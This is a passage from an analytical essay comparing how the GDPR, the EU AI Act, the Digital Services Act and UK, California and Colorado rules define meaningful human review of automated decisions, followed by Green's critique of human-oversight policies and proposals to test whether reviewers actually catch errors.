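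If 5% of the recruiter's 190 rejected applicants ask for a review and each review takes half an hour, a second reviewer needs almost five hours a day. Few may ask at first. Staney says that only the attorney general can enforce the law and that companies get 60 days to correct a violation. According to the National Law Review, a federal court also paused enforcement in April at the joint request of the attorney general and xAI, which was challenging Colorado's earlier AI law. Staney writes that the pause lasts until two weeks after the judge's decision, so the rules may apply from 1 January 2027 without anyone enforcing them.

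### Would 108 seconds be enough?

| Law | Competence | Information | Authority | Time | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, with the authorities' guidelines | Enough to change the decision | All relevant data | To change the decision | Not stated | General duty to show compliance |
| UK Act of 2025 | Only "meaningful" involvement | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | General duty to show compliance |
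| EU AI Act | Competence and training | The system's limits and output | To disregard or reverse the output | Not stated | System logs, kept for at least six months |
| Digital Services Act | "Appropriately qualified" | Not stated | Network must reverse unjustified decisions | "Timely" answer to the user | Published complaints and reversals |
| California | Can interpret the output | Output and other relevant information | To change the decision | Not stated | Not part of the test |
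| Colorado, first decision | Subject expertise | Substantial information besides the score | To review independently | "Reasonably necessary" | Employer must rebut the presumption |
| Colorado, review on request | Training | Relevant primary evidence | To approve, change or overrule | Answer within 45 days | Named reviewer, times and reasons (August draft) |

Whether the review counts depends on what the recruiter does with the 108 seconds. If she reads the scores and clicks "reject", her review should fail under the GDPR, the UK Act and California's test, and she could not rebut Colorado's presumption. If she reads a page of each CV, knows the job and sometimes overrules the ranking, her review would probably pass in California and might well pass in Britain and the EU. California's test is easier to meet because she should consider all the relevant data under the European guidelines, and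 an application is often longer than a page.

Under the AI Act, either recruiter could keep the same caseload if she had the right training and powers, although a regulator could argue that 108 seconds per case is not the "necessary support". The Digital Services Act doesn't cover hiring, but it also sets no caseload limit, so a social network's staff could decide 200 complaints a day.

Colorado comes closest to regulating a reviewer's workload, because an employer that relies on her review may have to justify how much time she had. The employer could argue that ten seconds is enough to spot a missing nursing licence. That argument would not work if the AI had marked an applicant down for a career break that the applicant had explained in a letter.

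None of these laws caps a reviewer's caseload or requires anyone to measure how many errors reviewers catch. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish indicators of accuracy for their software but not for their staff.

### Green's case against human oversight

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and concluded that they can do harm even when officials follow them.

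1. The rules assume that people can notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes.
2. Evidence suggests that people cannot do this reliably. They follow bad advice, overrule good advice, and often don't know which is which.
3. The rules therefore give little protection against the harm that justified them.
4. The presence of a person nevertheless makes a flawed algorithm look safe, so governments adopt tools that they would otherwise have to defend or drop.
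5. When something goes wrong, the agency and the company that sold the tool can blame the person who had the final say.

The evidence for the second step is strong but not uniform. The testers' approval of dangerous commands supports it, but Swedish radiologists with an AI found more cancers than radiologists without one, with hardly any more false alarms. Whether people can oversee a system depends on the system and the working conditions, so it is safer to treat Green's claim as a warning not to assume that they can.

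The fourth step is harder to prove, because it requires knowing what a government would have done without the rule. *State v. Loomis* (2016) shows how the reasoning can work. Wisconsin's supreme court let judges consult a commercial risk score when sentencing, even though its maker kept the method secret. The court relied partly on the fact that judges were free to disagree with the score.

Elish (2019) calls the person in the fifth step a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been looking at her phone, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment. They did not charge Uber, although federal investigators also blamed the company for poor supervision and doing too little about drivers' complacency.

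On paper, the laws on automated decisions avoid this outcome by placing the duties on companies rather than individual reviewers. A company can still shift the blame onto a reviewer internally. Colorado's draft records would list the recruiter's name beside every confirmed mistake, but they would also show how long she had to review it. They would protect her only if someone asked who set her quota.

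### What a person can add besides accuracy

Some scholars replying to Green accept that people are poor at spotting errors but defend human review for other reasons. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) distinguish correcting mistakes from roles such as taking responsibility, giving reasons and respecting the dignity of the person affected. They add that a law should specify which role the reviewer should fill, since someone good at one may be bad at another.

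The best reply is the right to contest a decision. The tenant in Colorado's example knows that an investigation cleared her and can tell the reviewer exactly where the mistake is. That makes the reviewer's task far easier than finding one error unprompted among 200 applications, so *r* should be higher. *Making review rights usable*, a comment that the graduate student Kerry Thornhill filed in Colorado, adds that people must learn the grounds for a decision before they can challenge it. Even then, the right helps only those who use it, and applicants who lack time or confidence may not.

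Accountability is a weaker reply, because an organisation can answer for a decision without a person approving each one. Dignity is a reason to want a human decision even when a machine would be more accurate, but it is a much better reason for offering a conversation or a reasoned letter than for having a reviewer spend 108 seconds on a CV.

Others argue for improving human review rather than reducing it. Planting test cases and having reviewers make a first judgement without the score could both help, though hiding the AI's verdict at first did not protect the heartbeat listeners. Green's own proposal is compatible with this view. He would require an agency to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and to give evidence that any planned human oversight works. The public would then review this justification before the agency could adopt the tool. The AI Act requires public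 bodies and some companies to describe their human oversight in an assessment before first use, but not to show that it works.

Green writes about governments, and a private employer has no public body to approve its hiring software, but it could still run the test. It might put 50 strong applications near the bottom of the ranking and count how many the recruiter picks out when she spends 108 seconds on each application and when she spends five minutes. At five minutes each, she could review only 72 applications a day and the employer would need nearly three recruiters, so the test would show how many more strong applications the extra salaries would help find. A recruiter who knows about the trial will probably read more carefully than usual, which is a reason to repeat it unannounced after the software is in use.
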